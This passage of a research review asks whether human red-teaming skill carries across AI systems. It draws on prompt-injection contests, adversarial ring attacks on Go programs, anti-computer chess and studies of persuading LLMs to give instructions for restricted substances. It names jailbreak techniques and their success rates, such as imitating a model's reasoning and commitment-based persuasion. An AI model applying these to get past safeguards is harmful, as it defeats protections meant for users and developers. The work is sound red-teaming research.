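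Contest scores don't correct for this effect. Dziemian and colleagues removed an input as a duplicate only if the contestant had already used exactly the same text on the same model in the same scenario. An input that worked on five models therefore counted as five successes, and changing one word made it a new input.

The same paper has the only published figures from either contest that link individuals to several models. Four people each wrote a group of near-identical attacks, and those groups worked on nine, six, five and five models. So at least a few people found an idea that worked on several models. But because the attacks in each group are almost the same by definition, the figures don't show whether any of the four could have come up with a different attack when the first one stopped working. Total successes against two of the open models, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, also rose sharply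 around the time contestants discovered attacks of this kind.

An analyst with the full records could separate new attacks from old ones fairly easily. Both papers already measure how similar any two attacks are by converting the text to a list of numbers and comparing the lists. The analyst could sort the successes by time, discard any that closely resembled an earlier success by anyone, and compare testers on the remaining successes. This would miss some copying, since a tester can reword an old input until it looks new.

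The multilingual study allows a rough comparison of this kind in English, where translation isn't an issue. Marx and Dunaiski found that 72.73% of the old conversations produced harmful output when a program sent them unchanged, and 88.05% did when people adapted them. The first figure may average over more models than the three the testers attacked. These figures suggest that replaying old attacks would have achieved about five-sixths of the testers' success rate. The testers added something, but judging their skill by the 88% alone would greatly overstate it.

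When an automated attacker moves to a new kind of input, its old attacks can work better or worse than the new ones it finds there. Zhang and colleagues had a program search for text attacks on GPT-5.4 mini, then tried the same attacks as pictures. On one set of tasks, none of the old attacks worked, but a new search using pictures found one that succeeded 7.1% of the time. On another set, the old attacks succeeded up to 21.3% of the time, while the new search reached only 4.0%. A study of human testers would therefore need to measure separately how well their old attacks carry over and how well they find new ones.

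### How much of the skill is general?

Three findings support the case for general skill. The weakest isiZulu and isiXhosa testers did worse than the best ones on more than one model. Four contestants each had an idea that worked on at least five models. Angell and colleagues found that the same attacks tend to work on models that represent text in similar ways. This last finding is usually a reason to distrust apparent tester transfer, but it also makes real transfer more likely. If two models share a weakness, a person who has understood it on one should find the other easier to break, even with a new input. This is a natural inference, but Angell and colleagues didn't study people.

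Some techniques also seem to work across systems. In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, inserting text that imitates the model's own reasoning was among the three most successful techniques against OpenAI's models, against Anthropic's models and against the open models. A tester who knew that technique could have used it on all three groups.

The same analysis also offers some evidence that skill is specific to a system. The open models had weaknesses that weren't among the leading ones overall. The three best techniques also differed between agents with tools, coding agents and agents that operate a computer, and only one technique was in the top three for more than one type. Someone who had learned what works on an email assistant might therefore have to start again with a coding agent, even if both ran on the same model. But contestants chose which techniques to use and where, so some of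 these differences may reflect who used a technique more than how well it suits the target.

Knowing the right technique may not matter very much. Averaged over all models, all but three of the techniques that Dziemian and colleagues list succeeded between 3.0% and 4.3% of the time, while success rates for individual models varied much more, from 0.5% to 8.5%. Most of a tester's skill may lie in how they carry out a technique, which these broad categories don't capture.

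The seven experts broke far more combinations on Haiku than on Opus, but Opus may be harder for everyone. Better evidence of system-specific skill would be one tester doing better than another on one model and worse on a second, which happens a few times in the multilingual table. For example, the isiXhosa tester did worse than the English tester on Gemini and slightly better on GPT-4o. But the two testers had only nine and 13 conversations per model, so this reversal could easily be due to chance, and they were working in different languages.

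There is some evidence of general skill, from a handful of people, and no direct evidence that one tester's advantage disappears or reverses on another language model. System-specific skill could still be substantial, since these studies could hardly have detected it and the differences between kinds of agent are a good reason to expect it. A tester who is good against one chatbot will probably be better than average against a similar one. Predicting how a good chatbot tester will do against a coding agent is much closer to guessing.

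## Can a weakness learned against one game program be used against another?

Games avoid some of the problems with the language model results. A game ends in a win or a loss, so no judge has to decide whether an attack worked, and researchers can freeze a program so that every attacker faces the same opponent. The most complete record comes from Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it.

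### How a weak player beat KataGo

KataGo is an open-source Go program that plays far better than any human. It learned mainly by playing against itself, which is called self-play. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program searches ahead before choosing a move. Researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines for each move.

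Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an automated attacker to beat the Go program KataGo. The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's weights. Because the attacker started from random play, the researchers trained it first against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as it improved.

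The first version of the attacker used a trick that had little to do with Go. When KataGo played without search, the attacker got it to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers blocked this with a fixed rule about passing and trained a new attacker against the patched program.

The new attacker found a much more serious weakness. It gets KataGo to form a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo could usually escape by capturing the small group in the middle, as an amateur would. Instead, it typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

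At 4,096 visits, where KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans, the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games. At ten million visits, it still won 72% of 50 games. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits to find the right move in five positions from games it had lost, and it chose a losing move in all five.

The attacker is otherwise a poor Go player. Tony Wang, a novice and one of the researchers, beat it twice, and it ranked at about a beginner's level on a public server. A rating system that gives each player a single score can't represent these results, because the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and novices beat the attacker.

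Wang and colleagues then ran the attacker, without further training, against two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). Those rates are low, but an ordinary player of its strength would have almost no chance of winning even once. The attacker was also at a disadvantage because it planned its moves by predicting KataGo's replies, and the other programs often replied differently.

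### What a person could do with it

Kellin Pelrine, another of the researchers, studied records of the attacker's games and then beat KataGo without a computer's help. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) dates the win to 2022 and calls him an amateur, which is true but may understate his skill. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* puts him at about 6 dan, roughly equivalent to an international master in chess. Pelrine said the method was "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult" to learn, according to Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*.

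He had to place a small group of stones as bait, get the program to surround it, surround the resulting ring, and make its capture certain before the program noticed the danger. He also had to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game. *Human games*, the project's collection of game records, gives these results:

| Opponent | Search (visits per move) | Pelrine's result |
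|---|---|---|
| JBXKata005, then the strongest bot available on the KGS Go server | Not stated | Won 14 of 15 |
| JBXKata005 with nine free opening stones | Not stated | Won |
| KataGo | 100,000 | Won |
| Leela Zero | 100,000 | Won |
| Leela Zero | 4,096 | Won 6 of 9 |

In the game he lost to JBXKata005, he still captured the ring, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. He therefore caused the failure he intended in all 15 games.

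JBXKata005 is a customised KataGo, so beating it is only weak evidence of transfer. Leela Zero is a better test because it is a separate program. Pelrine won 6 of 9 games against it, which gives a 95% interval for his win rate that starts at about 30%, well above the automated attacker's 6.1%. Leela Zero could use up to 40,000 visits against the attacker, so the two sets of games weren't equally hard, but Pelrine also won at 100,000 visits. He may have done better because he understood the plan and could adjust it when the opponent did something unexpected, or because he was a much better Go player than the attacker. The results can't separate these explanations, because they don't include weaker players who had studied the same games.

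A machine discovered the weakness. Enthusiasts and professionals had been playing and analysing games with KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited the ring. Pelrine turned a set of strange-looking games into a plan that a person could carry out against an unfamiliar opponent. The plan worked on Leela Zero because Leela Zero had the same flaw. Other people have since used it against Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai, so the method also transferred from person to person.

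Pelrine's wins are therefore a clear case of tester transfer, but they depended on one weakness that the programs shared. They are good evidence of targeted adversarial ability, but they don't show whether he could have found a different weakness in a program that lacked this one.

### Three defences and new attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. By May 2023, this had worked against the original attacker, which won none of 50 games even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against defended versions of KataGo. The retrained attacker won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, still by capturing a ring.

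In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested whether more thorough defences would hold. They attacked a version of KataGo that had been training on ring positions for about 17 months. They also put another version through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a new way to win and KataGo then trained against it.

For their third defence, the researchers trained a new program with a different type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and KataGo's developer had suggested that this might make large rings hard to judge. The new program used a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program played at about the level of a top professional.

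| Defence | Win rate of a newly trained attacker at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|
| 17 months of training that included ring positions | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

All three attackers won with rings. The original attacker also beat the vision transformer in 2.5% of games at 512 visits, without having trained against it. Convolution therefore can't be the whole cause, although Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would be safe. They think self-play is a likely cause. A program that only plays a copy of itself may rarely reach positions where its evaluation of rings matters, so training does little to correct that evaluation.

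*When Actions Disappear* (2026) provides some support from other games, mostly small forms of poker, where an attack on one self-play program also worked on others. But the attacker in that study could remove its opponent's legal moves, which no Go player can do.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tests a later design, which combines convolution with a transformer, against the original ring attacker. Tseng and colleagues describe the design as more robust but still vulnerable to ring positions. KataGo had already learned to beat the original attacker but still lost to new ones.

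Not every weakness carried over. Tseng and colleagues also found a "gift" attack, which gets KataGo to give up two stones needlessly and revives one of the attacker's dead groups. It won 91% of games against the December 2023 KataGo at 512 visits. It won no games against the original KataGo or the vision transformer, even when they used only four visits. Someone who had learned only this attack would have looked highly skilled if tested on the December 2023 KataGo, but not if tested on either of the other programs.

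Even ring attacks transferred unevenly. The attacker from the nine-round defence won 36% of games against the December 2023 KataGo at 4,096 visits, but an attacker trained against that KataGo won only 5% of games against the program from the nine-round defence.

### Pelrine tries the new attacks

Pelrine studied games by four of the new attackers and again tried to repeat their methods by hand. Tseng and colleagues describe how he did:

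| Method | Target | Visits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring, as used against the transformer | Vision transformer | 65,536 | Won; the easiest of the four |
| Ring around a large inner group | December 2023 KataGo | 4,096 | Won on the third attempt |
| Ring that needs several linked steps | December 2023 KataGo | 512 | Won after more than 20 attempts |
| Gift | December 2023 KataGo | 1 | Won without much difficulty |
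| Gift | December 2023 KataGo | 256 and 512 | Failed several times |

His ability to exploit rings carried over to a program with a different kind of network and to a KataGo that had trained against ring attacks. But his results against the December 2023 KataGo depended heavily on which method he copied. He won on the third attempt with one kind of ring, but needed more than 20 attempts with another, even though the program was searching much less. Practice may explain part of the difference, since he seems to have tried the harder method first.

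A tester who knew only the harder method might have given up after ten games and reported that the defence worked. A tester's chance of finding a flaw therefore depends on which methods they know as well as on their skill.

The gift attack was hard for a different reason. It works only if KataGo searches enough to rate the gift highly but not enough to reach its consequences. Tseng and colleagues think the automated attacker can strike this balance across the whole board more precisely than a person can. Understanding the weakness wasn't enough to exploit it at higher levels of search.

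Pelrine added an idea of his own to the harder ring attack, one that the automated attacker doesn't seem to use. In the game he won, his final threat against the ring also served another purpose, which may have led KataGo to miss the danger. This is slight evidence that he could develop a method as well as copy one.

### OpenAI Five against the public

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. OpenAI Five, a program that controls a whole team, beat the world champions on 13 April 2019. Five days later, OpenAI let the public play against the program. OpenAI knew that clever strategies could beat its earlier one-on-one bot and wanted to find out how far they could also beat OpenAI Five.

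*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that 3,193 teams played 7,257 games against Five over four days. Five won 7,215 games, and 29 teams won the other 42. Five's wins include 3,140 games that people abandoned, sometimes before the main game had begun. Excluding those games raises the human share of wins from 0.6% to 1.0%.

One team won ten of the 42 games, as Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reported. The other 28 winning teams therefore shared 32 wins, so at least 24 of them won exactly once. (Engadget also says that three other teams won three games in a row. That would bring the total to at least 44, so one of the published figures must be slightly wrong.)

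The wins may have been more concentrated among individuals than among teams. GamesBeat reports 115 winning players, but 29 teams of five would have 145 places, so some people probably won with more than one team.

The team with ten wins got them in a row and repeated one strategy, according to ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2*. The strategy was split-pushing, in which players attack different parts of the map instead of gathering for one big fight. People won only about one game in 170 overall, so ten in a row can't have been luck. The strategy also makes sense because Berner and colleagues say that Five relied heavily on large group battles. This team had probably found a weakness it could exploit reliably.

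The evidence for the other teams is much weaker. Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, was the first to beat Five. GamesBeat reports that 63% of the winning players held Immortal rank, the game's highest. Many of the teams that won only once may have played Dota 2 very well and had some luck, rather than exploited a particular weakness in Five.

The one-on-one bot had been easier to exploit. At a 2017 event, people played over 1,000 games against it and were free to win by any means. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* lists three types of successful exploit, including luring the game's computer-controlled soldiers into chasing the player. After Five's public matches, OpenAI said that nobody had found exploits that were easy to carry out, according to *Our New DoTA-Playing Overlords*. The earlier bot's weaknesses don't seem to have carried over to Five, even though the same company built both.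 But a game between two full teams is very different from a duel, and some of the old tricks may not have been worth trying.

In May and June 2019, OpenAI trained a second version of Five from scratch, and it won over 98% of its games against the original. Having the ten-win team play the new version with the same strategy would have been a better test of whether the method worked on more than one program, but the public matches had already ended by then.

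### Opponents that stay the same

Pelrine could fail more than 20 times against the December 2023 KataGo because the program didn't change between games. A human opponent would probably stop falling for the ring after losing to it once or twice. The developer of a live AI service might also notice the failed attempts and block the method before it worked. Tseng and colleagues suggest a similar defence, in which the program is updated while attackers are still learning. Against such a target, a tester would need to think of new ideas quickly, an ability that these games hardly measured.

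The Go results also depend mainly on one person, who co-wrote both papers and knew the weakness unusually well. Other players used the ring attack too, so he wasn't unique, but Wang and colleagues don't say how many people tried it and failed.

KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and the vision transformer all learned through similar forms of self-play. A harder test of transfer would use a strong Go program trained differently, for example against a varied population of opponents. Tseng and colleagues propose this kind of training as a possible defence but didn't test it. If the ring attack failed against such a program, Pelrine would have to find a new weakness without the help of an automated attacker.

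## Is skill against machines the same as skill against people?

Chess has a long record of the same people playing against both humans and machines. A player's rating sums up their results against other people. Between 1986 and 1997, the Dutch insurer Aegon sponsored a yearly event in The Hague where people played only against programs, according to The Chesspedia. Comparing players' ratings with their Aegon scores gives a rough test of whether skill against people carries over to machines.

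### Programs that searched well and planned badly

A chess program of that period tried out its own moves, the opponent's replies, and so on until it ran out of time. It then scored the resulting positions with a rough formula that counted the pieces and considered factors such as the king's safety. If the program looked ten moves ahead (five by each side) and an opponent's plan took 16 moves to work, the score gave little or no warning. Computer scientists call this the horizon effect.

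Faster hardware only slowly increased how far ahead chess programs could search. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, and even with ideal shortcuts, searching each extra move ahead multiplies the work by about six. A program ten times as fast could therefore search only a little more than one move further.

Anti-computer play took advantage of this. Players kept the position closed, with pawns blocking each other, so the program's search found few captures or threats and long plans mattered more. They also avoided sharp exchanges, which the program would calculate better. The Independent's *CHESS* gave this advice alongside the game in which the Dutch grandmaster John van der Wiel beat the program HIARCS to win the 1995 tournament. HIARCS had helped him by locking the centre of the board with a pawn advance on its fourth move.

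Van der Wiel said of beating computers, "You can't do it just with normal chess," and credited his skill at other games, especially bridge. The remark comes from the organisers' notes on the 1997 entrants, which Lonnie (1997) copied to an internet forum in *AEGON 1997 breakdown of opponents from their webpage*.

### Did human ratings predict scores at Aegon?

People easily beat the programs at first. Chessprogramming wiki's *Aegon 1989* gives the totals as 57½ to 23, though one must be off by half a point because every game adds one point. In 1990, a program finished first for the only time, on a tie-break (Chessprogramming wiki, *Aegon 1990*). Programs later outscored people overall, but a person still finished first each year.

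| Year | People's points | Programs' points | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 57½ | 23 | Ad van den Berg and Fred van der Vliet, 5 of 5 |
| 1990 | 47 | 37 | Jeroen Piket and Edgar Blokhuis, 5 of 6 |
| 1993 (probably) | 93½ | 98½ | John Nunn and David Bronstein, shared first |
| 1996 | 137½ | 162½ | Yasser Seirawan, 6 of 6 |
| 1997 | 148½ | 151½ | Yona Kosashvili, 6 of 6 |

The 1993 figures come from The Independent's *Chess*, which called that event the first time the programs had outscored people. The Chesspedia dates this first to 1996, but the newspaper was reporting on the 1993 event at the time. Seirawan's perfect score is in the Computer Chess Club Archives. Hartston (1997), in *Chess*, described Kosashvili's six wins as "no-risk anti-computer chess".

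Ratings broadly predicted results. In *Aegon Results*, a forum post, Exner (1997) breaks down that year's top 26 places by title. Ten went to grandmasters, four to international masters (the next title down) and 12 to programs. No untitled player finished that high in the field of 100. The organisers' notes list 12 grandmasters, so if the line-up didn't change, all but two finished in the top 26.

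The 1996 scores show a similar pattern. With Seirawan's added, scores are available for 20 of the people in the notes. Six grandmasters averaged 4.9 points out of six, seven international masters averaged 3.4 and seven untitled players averaged 2.8. People who did well are overrepresented in the notes, since the other 30 human entrants must have averaged only about 2.2 for the totals to add up. The event also used a Swiss system, which pairs entrants with similar scores as the rounds go on, so strong players met stronger programs and the raw scores understate their advantage.

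It is harder to tell whether some people had a particular gift for beating programs. The best candidate may be Nico Kuijf, who worked in Aegon's automation department and had written chess database software. Programs that scored three points in 1996 had performed at the level of a human rated between 2,200 and 2,364. Kuijf, rated 2,274, was therefore about as strong as a middling program and could expect about three points, but he scored four. Kosashvili, then rated 2,570, also scored four that year, though based on their ratings he would have been expected to take about 85% of the points in games against Kuijf.

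One extra point in six games could easily be luck. Rob Hartoch, an international master, scored 1½ one year and 4½ the next. But Kuijf had two other good years, scoring 4½ in 1995 and coming second in 1992. Luck is less likely to explain three good years, unless his bad ones are missing from the notes.

Johan van Mil's result is more striking but probably weaker evidence, because luck could explain it. He was an international master rated 2,410 with a particular interest in computer chess, and he tied with Seirawan for second place in 1997 with 5½ points out of six, according to MIT News. A player evenly matched with the programs, who wins 35% of games, draws 30% and loses 35%, would have about a 1.1% chance of scoring at least that well. If 50 such players entered the tournament, the chance that at least one would do so is 43%.

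Some early specialists also lost their advantage. Lex Jongsma won all six games in 1988 and became known for an unusual opening move that confused the programs and caused programmers years of work. His rating had stayed between 2,200 and 2,300 for years, but in 1996 he scored only two points. Van den Berg, who finished ahead of the grandmaster Hans Ree in 1989, scored three. Leading grandmasters were still winning the tournament by then, which suggests that the specialists had relied more on weaknesses that programmers could fix, and the grandmasters more on general chess skill. The organisers were also attracting stronger grandmasters by the 1990s, which may explain part of the difference.

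### When the programs became much stronger

Adapting to a machine can also take players away from what they do best. Garry Kasparov chose unusual openings against IBM's Deep Blue in 1997 so that the program couldn't rely on its stored opening moves. He lost the match and wrote that while playing anti-computer chess he had also been playing "anti-Kasparov chess".

Patient play could still win games in 2002, when Vladimir Kramnik, then world champion, used it to beat Deep Fritz twice. Later in the match he gave up a piece to start an attack, which was risky against a program that defended such positions very well, and he lost that game. The match ended 4–4. ChessBase published an argument, made when people and programs were level, that computers would not inevitably pull ahead because human players were improving too.

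Computers did pull ahead, and programs that learned from data became at least as good as people at long-term planning. Some later programs sampled promising lines of play instead of checking every line to a certain depth, which made them better at long-term strategy but more likely to miss a trap. Avoiding tactics is bad advice against these programs, so a player who had learned from the machines of the 1990s that computers can't plan would have had to learn nearly the opposite.

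People can beat a program that is far stronger than they are only by exploiting a specific flaw, like the one behind the ring attack on KataGo.

### Persuasion without a persuader

Testers who talk a chatbot into something it should refuse seem to be doing what social engineers do when they trick people into giving up information or access. If the same methods of persuasion work on chatbots and people, some of the skill might carry over.

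Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Call Me A Jerk*, tested seven principles of persuasion on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. The principles come from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author of the paper. The researchers asked the model either to insult the user or to explain how to make a restricted substance. They paired each persuasive message with a control that made the same request without the principle. Across 28,000 conversations, the model complied with 33% of the control messages and 72% of the persuasive ones.

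*Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), the larger follow-up, tested three models that reason before answering: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Each request was for instructions to make one of six regulated substances. The study covered seven principles, with two versions of each message, and ran 500 conversations for each combination, or 126,000 in total. Compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%.

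| Principle | What it relies on | Insults, GPT-4o mini (2025) | Substances, three models (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Having agreed to something smaller | 19% → 100% | 47% → 83% |
| Unity | A shared identity | 2% → 47% | 23% → 45% |
| Social proof | What others do | 90% → 96% | 57% → 76% |
| Authority | Deference to experts | 32% → 72% | 25% → 35% |
| Scarcity | Limited time or supply | 13% → 85% | 54% → 63% |
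| Liking | Praise and similarity | 28% → 50% | 19% → 26% |
| Reciprocity | Returning a favour | 12% → 23% | 24% → 31% |

Every principle helped in both studies, but their ranking changed a lot. Scarcity added 72 percentage points in 2025 and nine in 2026. The two studies used different models, requests and wording, and Meincke and colleagues warn that the size of each effect depends heavily on how they worded the principle. A tester who knows Cialdini's seven principles therefore has seven reasonable things to try, but would still have to find out which principle works on the target, and in what wording.

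Overall, persuasion multiplied the odds of compliance by about five in the first study and about two in the second. The reasoning models' traces sometimes identified the persuasion attempt, and one described the user as "trying to butter me up". Meincke and colleagues compare this to people becoming harder to persuade once they recognise a tactic.

For the 2026 experiment, the researchers ran a pilot and kept only substances for which the models neither always refused nor always complied. The 16-point rise therefore shows little about requests that a model refuses every time, which are often the ones a developer most wants tested.

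It is also unclear how closely the models' behaviour resembles being persuaded. Several of the messages set up an imagined scene in which one character makes the request and the model answers as another. The scarcity message was written in a computer data format, which people wouldn't use to hurry each other. Commitment may work because a model that has just answered one question tends to continue in the same way, even if it has nothing like a person's wish to be consistent. Meincke and colleagues say they don't know the cause, but they think the most likely one is that models pick up social patterns from human writing and from the human feedback used to train them.

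Neither experiment used a human persuader. The researchers fixed the messages in advance, and nobody tried a different approach after reading a refusal. They also didn't send the same messages to people for comparison. The results therefore show that some methods known from work on people also work on models, but not whether someone who uses those methods well on people would use them well on models. Meincke and colleagues say that these tactics need no special expertise. If they are right, an expert persuader may have little advantage over anyone who has read the list, at least with messages this simple. An experiment on social engineers would have to test the same participants against both people and models and compare their scores.

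### Leading people and leading models

*Measuring Human Leadership Skills with AI Agents* (Weidmann, Xu and Deming, 2025) directly compares skill with people and skill with machines, but for cooperation. Its 249 participants each led six teams of humans and six teams of AI agents running on GPT-4o. About half led the humans first.

Each team of a leader and three followers tried to solve a puzzle, such as finding out what was wrong with a machine. Each member had some clues that the others lacked. Followers could talk only to the leader, who questioned them by text chat, combined the clues and divided 100 percentage points among five possible answers. The correct split might be 50–50 between two answers. The researchers wrote new puzzles for the study, so GPT-4o couldn't have seen the answers in training.

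A leader one standard deviation above average got 53% of the answers exactly right, compared with 10% for a leader one standard deviation below. The correlation between leaders' scores with human teams and with AI teams was 0.67, or 0.81 after correcting for noise in the scores (95% interval 0.72 to 0.88). If scores follow a bell curve, the top tenth of leaders by AI score would average about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean with human teams. A leader at that level would beat about 88% of the original group.

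Some of that overlap comes from skills unrelated to dealing with others, such as typing fast and solving logic puzzles, which help a person do well with any team. Weidmann and colleagues measured these skills beforehand and adjusted for them, which lowered the corrected correlation to 0.69. Under the earlier formula for testers, where the correlation is G/(G + S), the kind of team would account for nearly a third of the remaining variation in skill.

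Good leaders of both human teams and AI teams asked more questions, had more back-and-forth, and said "we" and "us" more often, but they didn't write more words. Expressing positive emotion was associated with better results from human teams but not from AI teams. Skill at recognising emotions in faces was related to success with both, slightly more strongly with people, though that difference could be due to chance.

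*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2025) addresses the related question of whether people who are good at solving problems alone also do well with an AI partner. Riedl and Weidmann analysed data from 667 people who worked on reasoning tasks with and without AI help. GPT-4o raised performance by 29 percentage points, and Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, raised it by 23. Using item response theory, they found that solving problems alone and solving them with AI were distinct abilities.

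People who were better at working out what others know, and at adapting to it, did better with the AI but not when working alone. People who were good at solving problems also did best overall with AI, but a test of how well someone solves problems alone would miss part of what makes them good at getting useful answers from a model.

The two studies fit together quite well. Getting information out of someone else is a different skill from solving the puzzle yourself, and people who have the first skill seem able to use it with both humans and models.

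These studies measured cooperation rather than attack. The AI followers' only task was to share their clues, so a leader who asked a clear question would usually get a useful answer. In red teaming, the developer has trained the target to refuse, so a clear question often fails. The leadership study also made its two tasks as alike as possible, with matched puzzles and equivalent instructions for the human and AI followers. Deceiving a receptionist and jailbreaking a chatbot have much less in common. The 0.81 is therefore an optimistic comparison for red teaming, where the true figure could easily be much lower.

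### A target that can be reset

A tester can usually restart a conversation with a model as often as they like, from the same state each time, so persistence helps far more than it does against people. Suppose a skilled social engineer succeeds on 10% of tries and a clumsy one on 2%, and an employee will report anyone who fails twice. The skilled attacker succeeds 19% of the time and the clumsy one 4%, an advantage of nearly five to one. If both have 200 independent tries at a model with the same chances per try, the clumsy one succeeds at least once 98% of the time and the skilled one almost always, so the advantage nearly disappears.

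Resetting also lets a tester run experiments by changing one phrase, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the answer changes. A tester can't do this with a person, who will remember the previous conversation and wonder why the caller is asking again.

A model normally doesn't retain information about an attacker between conversations or alert others to them. But the company that runs it may keep logs, look for suspicious patterns and close accounts, and some products do save memories between conversations. A tester working against a closely monitored service is therefore more like a social engineer, for whom a failed attempt has consequences.

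Models also fail on inputs that no person would fall for. A request in an unusual encoding would only puzzle a receptionist, as would text that imitates a model's own reasoning, which was one of the more successful techniques in the 2026 prompt injection contest. People have weaknesses that models don't share in the same form. They get tired, worry about their jobs, and may give in to end an awkward conversation. A model has no job to lose, but a message about an angry boss might still influence it because models respond to social cues in text.

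Regan, Biswas and Zhou found in *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess* that chess players make larger errors when either side is well ahead, and that this effect is much stronger in humans than in computers. Someone who wins many games by waiting for opponents to get careless in lopsided positions should therefore gain less from this against a program.

### Which human skills should carry over

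None of these studies had the same people attack both humans and models, so we can only infer a likely answer for red teaming from their results and the differences between the tasks.

The skill most likely to carry over is working out what the other party knows, what it has understood and why it has just refused. This skill helped people working with AI in Riedl and Weidmann's study, and successful leaders of both kinds of team asked more questions. An attacker needs the same information, though the target has less reason to provide it. A social engineer's habit of building up to a request in small steps should also help, since commitment had the largest effect of the seven principles in both persuasion experiments. Subject knowledge should help against either target, just as skill at puzzles helped leaders with both kinds of team.

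Warmth and charm should carry over less well. Positive emotion helped only with human teams, and liking was among the weakest principles in 2026, adding seven points. Skills that depend on a voice, a face or a uniform are of little use in a text chat. A perfect first impression also has little value if the target keeps no memory of failed attempts, although someone used to having only one chance might do comparatively well where attempts are limited or monitored.

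Testers need some skills that they are unlikely to learn from manipulating people. Trying hundreds of variations and recording the results is more like laboratory work than conversation, and knowledge of odd input formats comes from using models. A good social engineer could presumably learn both, but might do worse than a less persuasive person who already has them.

The relative importance of skill with machines and skill with people should also depend on the assignment. A tester who plants instructions in an email may need to fool the assistant that reads it without alarming the person who owns the inbox. Skill at writing believable messages helps with the owner, even if a much cruder message would have worked on the assistant. When the only target is a chatbot that can be reset at will, experience with models probably matters more than experience with people.

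## Does human skill keep up with stronger systems and automated attackers?

Someone who learns to break chatbots this year will face different ones next year. Their skill could lose its value if newer models become too hard for people to break, or if programs learn to break them better than people can.

### A forecast from models attacking models

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tried to predict when targets will become too capable for human testers. They had language models attack each other in more than 600 attacker-target pairings, then extended the trend to humans without testing any people.

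The 22 attackers were open models with half a billion to 72 billion parameters. The researchers removed the attackers' safety training so they would not refuse to take part. The 29 targets included the same models with their safety training intact, plus closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Attackers used up to four published methods on 50 harmful requests, with about 25 attempts per request. A request counted as a success if any attempt worked, and each attacker-target pair's score was the success rate of its best method.

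The researchers measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with 14 subject categories, from law to physics. Attackers' average success rose almost linearly with their exam scores. The highest success rate any attacker achieved against a target fell gradually as the target's score approached 62%, the strongest attacker's score, then dropped quickly above that.

The fitted relation uses the log-odds of each score, logit(*x*) = log(*x*/(1 − *x*)). If the attacker scores *a* and the target scores *t*, the capability gap is

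$$\delta = \text{logit}(a) - \text{logit}(t)$$

and the median trend across targets is

$$\text{logit}(\text{success rate}) = 1.73\,\delta - 0.79$$

When the attacker and target have equal scores, the predicted success rate is 31%. Each additional point in the attacker's favour multiplies the odds of success by about 5.6.

To make a forecast for people, Panfilov and colleagues entered an assumed human score of 89.8% into the formula. The table shows the formula's predictions for that score and for a tester who scored 50%.

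| Target's exam score | Predicted success, tester at 89.8% | Predicted success, tester at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | 4% |
| 90% | 30% | 1% |
| 95% | 11% | 0.3% |
| 99% | 0.7% | 0.02% |

The forecast therefore depends heavily on a number that nobody measured. Few people would score 89.8% across law, chemistry, history and the rest, and 50% may well be closer for many good testers. But a success rate of 1% against a 90% model is hard to believe. The seven experts in Zhang and colleagues' 2026 study broke both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which are far more capable than any attacker in the pairings. (They were doing prompt injection and tried thousands of strategies, so this isn't a direct test of the formula.)

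The more basic problem is using an exam score to estimate a person's attacking skill. This works for models because their abilities tend to rise together, so a model that scores high in chemistry usually also writes better attacks. There is little reason to expect the same of people. Among the well-known jailbreakers Inie and colleagues interviewed, some had doctorates and others had no qualification beyond high school. Even among the models, attacking success correlated more strongly with scores in subjects such as psychology and philosophy than in the sciences.

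The attacker models also handled each request separately, as few people would, so a trick that worked on one request didn't help with the next. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and describe people as "lifelong learners" who carry a new exploit from one harmful request to another. The models were also following methods that people had designed, so their success rates show how well a model carries out somebody else's plan. A person who thinks of a better plan can raise success rates across the whole range of capability gaps. The study has some evidence of this, since the best of the four methods kept working across larger gaps than the others.

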